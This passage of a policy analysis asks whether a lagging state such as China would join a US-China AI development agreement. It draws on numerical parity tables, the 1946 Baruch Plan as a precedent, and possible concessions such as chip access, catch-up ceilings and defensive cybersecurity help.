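The four-step claim is about the state that fears theft, but the state that is behind must also decide whether to join an agreement. A limit on AI development would freeze the gap between them, and a shared security duty would block theft, the cheapest way to close it. The state that is behind may therefore reject the same terms that persuade the leading state to join.

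### What the state behind gains and gives up

A state that is behind would be safer if it joined an agreement, since a catastrophe would hurt it as much as anyone. It would also benefit because its rival would stop advancing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which supports a deal between the United States and China, points out that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit China.

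In return, the state behind would give up most of its ways of catching up. It could no longer train larger models. It would have to promise not to steal the leader's weights, and better defenses would probably stop it anyway. It would also have to let inspectors in and might have to stop publishing its best models, because weights that anyone can download can't be secured. Ending open releases would hurt China, whose developers compete by giving models away. But *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that in July China was already moving toward keeping its most capable models closed.

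A freeze also keeps the state that is behind from catching up for as long as the agreement lasts.

The earlier comparison of racing and joining works for this state too, with the values reversed. Parity is now worth 1, staying behind 0.4 and a catastrophe 0. The chance of catastrophe is again 10 percent in a race and 2 percent under an agreement. Let x_R be the chance that the state behind reaches parity in a race, and x_L its chance under the agreement, whether through permitted research or theft. It should join when:

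0.98 × (0.4 + 0.6x_L) > 0.90 × (0.4 + 0.6x_R)

The table sets this beside the condition for the state ahead.

| Chance of parity in a race (x_R) | State behind joins only if x_L is above | State ahead joins only if x_L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 23% |
| 30% | 22% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 59% | 78% |

Every row has a range that both states would accept, because the agreement makes both safer. In the second row, the state that is ahead would refuse if poor security gave its rival a 50 percent chance of parity under the agreement, and the state that is behind would refuse if strict security cut that chance to 5 percent. The state that is behind would accept a complete halt with perfect security only if its chance of catching up in a race were below about 6 percent.

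There can be no terms that both governments would accept if they disagree about how a race would go. Suppose the state ahead thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of catching up, while the rival thinks it has a 70 percent chance. The state ahead will accept at most a 23 percent chance of parity under the agreement, and the rival will demand at least 59 percent.

Strict security is less likely to drive a rival away if the rival faces it whether or not it signs. When the state ahead improves its security only as part of the agreement, the rival can keep the option of stealing a model by refusing to sign. Refusing no longer preserves that option if the state ahead secures its models first. If that cut x_R from 30 to 10 percent, the rival would need only a 4 percent chance of parity under the agreement, down from 22 percent.

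A race could also leave the lagging state much further behind than it is now. If falling far behind were worth only 0.2, a state with a 30 percent chance of catching up would value racing at 0.396, only slightly more than a complete freeze, at 0.392.

### Goldstein and Salib's threat

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in their Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to throttle China, using trade restrictions as leverage for a deal that binds both countries.

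In terms of the table, the threat makes refusal less attractive. If restrictions cut China's chance of parity in a race from 50 to 10 percent, the chance it demands under an agreement would fall from 40 to 4 percent. But the United States would become more demanding, and its limit would drop from 60 to 23 percent.

Some evidence suggests that China might reject strict security rules. McGuire, who worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is eight months behind in AI and that its government believes it can close the gap. When the two countries held an AI dialogue in 2024, he writes, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they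 think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When an American columnist in Beijing mentioned the nuclear cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

McGuire would put pressure on China immediately by closing loopholes in export controls, widening the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and keeping the controls out of any safety talks. China would then be so worried about American AI that even modest limits on it would seem worthwhile. This might well make Beijing more willing to sign, but it would make Washington less willing, because a state with a large and secure lead has the most to lose by joining. Goldstein and Salib's proposal at least gives China something for signing, because the threat goes away when it does.

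One objection to using chips as leverage is that Beijing may not want them. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) says so outright, and ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that a Chinese regulator has repeatedly told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. McGuire counters that Chinese companies and officials call export controls the biggest constraint on their AI. Both could be right, because Beijing is reluctant to depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Chipmaking equipment may give Washington more leverage. Chiu's *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (2026) reports that China's own machines for printing advanced chips are not ready for production, though servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up their development.

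The United States has also been selling China access to the AI chips it would have to threaten to withhold. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in return for giving the US Treasury 15 percent of the revenue. That December, the administration approved sales of a better chip, the H200. Washington tightened its controls again in November 2026, but Rhodium Group says in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, that US policy could still move toward either making deals or firm enforcement, and expects something in between. China has little reason to give up its AI ambitions to avoid restrictions that it expects Washington to bargain away later.

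Carrying out the threat would also hurt Americans. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American business more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Chip controls would be a much narrower break, but China can retaliate in other markets. American farmers lost billions of dollars in soybean sales while trade talks stalled in 2025.

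Pressure meant to end a race could instead start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese officials already describe American chip controls as containment.

The threat of restrictions is probably most useful when the United States pairs it with an incentive. The threat alone makes refusing an agreement worse than accepting second place, but it doesn't make second place any more acceptable. A government that signed only to avoid restrictions would look for a way out of the agreement.

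### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy from mining onward, work on bombs would stop, and inspectors would look for violations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. Most of this came from an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added mandatory inspections backed by sanctions and insisted that no Security Council member could veto them.

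The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under the American plan, control would come in stages, and the United States would reduce its stockpile only after each stage was working (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented its alternative, which was to destroy all atomic weapons within three months.

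The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto and objected that inspection, as Time magazine put it, "could not be reconciled with national security". It later softened its position on inspection. A scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

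American officials never considered compromising on the stages. They saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was going home, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

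Espionage gave the Soviet bomb program a head start. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Stalin started a crash program to build a bomb that August, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. By most estimates, espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, but they still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium.

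Fuchs didn't confess until January 1950, so American negotiators in 1946 didn't know how much of their bomb design the Soviets had, and many officials expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. This resembles the disagreement in the numerical example, because a secret theft makes the thief more confident about a race than its rival realizes, and the rival then offers too little to get the thief to join an agreement. In the four-step claim, the victim refuses because it fears theft, but a theft that has already succeeded can also make the thief refuse.

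Historians dispute whether any American offer could have worked. Forty years later, Gromyko argued that none could, writing that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his weapons either. Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, called the failure a tragedy of mutual distrust, in which the two sides couldn't agree on the kind of authority or the stages. Others blame Baruch's ban on the veto, which divided even American officials. Stalin's papers support Gromyko more than Baruch's critics, because the bomb program began ten months before Baruch spoke. But they can't show what Stalin would have done if Truman had offered to destroy his bombs first.

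Espionage was also probably not the main reason Stalin refused. He wanted a bomb whether or not he had the American design, though stealing it made refusing easier.

AI proposals most resemble the Baruch Plan in the order of their steps. A state with weaker models would have to accept inspectors and a cap on its training while the state ahead kept using better models. In one respect, the usual AI proposal offers the weaker state less than the Baruch Plan did. The plan promised that nobody would have bombs in the end, but a freeze on AI leaves the better models running and sets no date for equality.

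In other respects the AI problem is easier than the nuclear one was. The Soviet Union had no bombs in 1946, while China has models that trail the American ones by months. The American stockpile also grew during the UN talks, from about half a dozen weapons in mid-1946 to about two dozen by mid-1948, by Goldschmidt's count. An AI agreement that took effect for both sides at once would at least stop the leading state from extending its lead while the later stages were negotiated.

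In the short run, theft matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb after Klaus Fuchs passed it the American design, while a stolen model works as soon as the thief has chips to run it on. But the bomb design stayed useful for years, while a stolen model soon goes out of date unless the developer it was stolen from has stopped improving it.

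### Bargains that might bring in both

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any bargain can satisfy both the United States and China. The concessions that would attract China, such as time to catch up and access to American methods, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

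The table suggests some room for agreement if both governments think a race is dangerous and roughly agree on who would win it. It is still unclear what the state ahead could offer whose value to its rival would outweigh the harm from the resulting leaks.

#### Access to models and chips

The state ahead could share the benefits of AI with any member that meets the security standard. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI. That treaty is a precedent for sharing benefits because it offers civilian nuclear technology in exchange for restraint, but it also allows some members to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest. China is one of the members allowed to have them, and it would be very unlikely to accept a place among the restricted members in a treaty on AI.

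Offering a model through an online service keeps its weights in the country, but customers can still distill it by training their own models on its outputs, and the more useful the access is, the more they can copy. The leading state could limit this by offering only models well below its best, but China has good models of its own and would gain little from them.

Chips would be worth more to the state behind, and their sale can carry conditions. The H200 licenses, for example, cap sales to China at 50 percent of the volume sold to American customers and require checks on buyers to prevent military use, according to Brookings. An agreement could also require buyers to protect any frontier model they run on the chips to a set security level. But delivered chips are hard to take back, and they could be used to run a stolen model. Computing power rented from a data center abroad is safer for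 the state ahead, which can switch it off, but that also makes it worth less to the state behind. MacCarthy notes that Washington has already shown it can use export controls to make an American model unavailable overnight.

MacCarthy's own, more modest proposal is that the United States and China keep their markets open to each other's models if those models pass agreed tests for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks. This would leak almost nothing, since the models are already on sale, but it would not narrow the gap between the two countries.

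#### Catching up to a set point

*AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, goes furthest toward offering equality to the state that is behind. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. They pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team published the plan, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that letting other countries reach the frontier is one of its main principles.

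Plan A deals with leaks by deciding in advance what to give away. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, developers would publish nearly all their research, including training methods, but secure the weights so tightly that even their own researchers couldn't see them. Once both countries had reached the ceiling, neither would gain much from stealing the other's weights. A right to catch up can therefore partly replace a security duty between members, though outsiders would still want to steal the weights.

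The United States would lose a huge part of its lead under Plan A, according to Planned Obsolescence, which favors the plan. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the plan's figures for shares of the world's computing power. The United States falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China rises from 8 percent to 20. If the deal collapsed, each side is supposed to destroy the other's new data centers, which would restore the American advantage of ten to one. But China would still have what it learned from the research, and Forethought doubts that either government would destroy so much of the world economy.

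Cheating is also harder to deter when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. In Gan's model, such a follower would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan finds that verified safety research by both sides makes an agreement last longer, in one example 25.5 months instead of about 19.

A smaller concession might be enough. Suppose that closing a third of the gap is worth as much to each state as a one-in-three chance of closing all of it. In the second row of the table, the state behind would then accept an agreement only if it could close at least 22 percent of the gap, and the state ahead would let it close up to 41 percent. If the gap is seven months, that is between one and a half and three months of progress. Negotiators could write this into an agreement as a ceiling for each country,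 with the lower ceiling rising for a while after the higher one has stopped. China would still be in second place, so this bargain depends on Goldstein and Salib being wrong about how much permanently being second matters to China. Setting a date to review the remaining gap might help.

#### Help with defense

The leading state could also help its rival defend itself. MacCarthy writes that American officials worry that China will use advanced models to attack American infrastructure, and that Chinese leaders worry about the reverse. The United States could offer to use its best models to find and fix security flaws in Chinese hospitals, banks and power grids, which would address a danger that China already takes seriously. This wouldn't help China train a better model, and it would leave the American lead intact.

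But, as with inspections, whoever finds the flaws learns how to attack the systems, so China would have to trust American tools inside its networks. The United States would also reveal which flaws its models can find. The two sides could limit these risks by sharing fixes for widely used software that both run and leaving out government networks.

Of the possible bargains, offering defensive help to states that are behind involves the least that could leak. This help seems too small to compensate them for being in second place by itself, but it could make a right to catch up partway more attractive.

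### Countries without frontier models

The security duty is a very light burden for countries that have no frontier model to guard. They would mainly have to keep stolen models out of their data centers and help trace chips. They would give up no realistic chance of leading, and they would gain protection from a race they couldn't influence. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which they follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

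The United States could offer these states access to chips in return for accepting strict security rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better than the Biden administration's rules had, and using chips as leverage. An agreement could link a country's tier to how well it protects models and tracks hardware. This offer should appeal far more to small states than to China, because small states can't easily make their own chips.

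The risk of leaks returns when a country that is behind hosts a large data center. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns that every new deployment abroad adds another route for diverting chips. A site that runs a frontier model also holds a copy of its weights, so the host country would need the same security as the developer. This could be expensive for a government with few specialists. Members of the agreement could avoid most of these problems by letting the country host only models weaker than the protected ones, or by paying for the guards.

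Some countries without frontier models have plenty of bargaining power. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and the Netherlands supplies the machines that print them. Friedman expects such countries to demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits, and criticizes *AI 2040* for assuming that they would join easily. They may also resent being left out. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) complains that the United States and China have kept the rest of the world, Europe included, out of the conversation. A country that had no part in writing the rules might be slow to shut down a profitable data center that Washington or Beijing suspected of running a stolen model.
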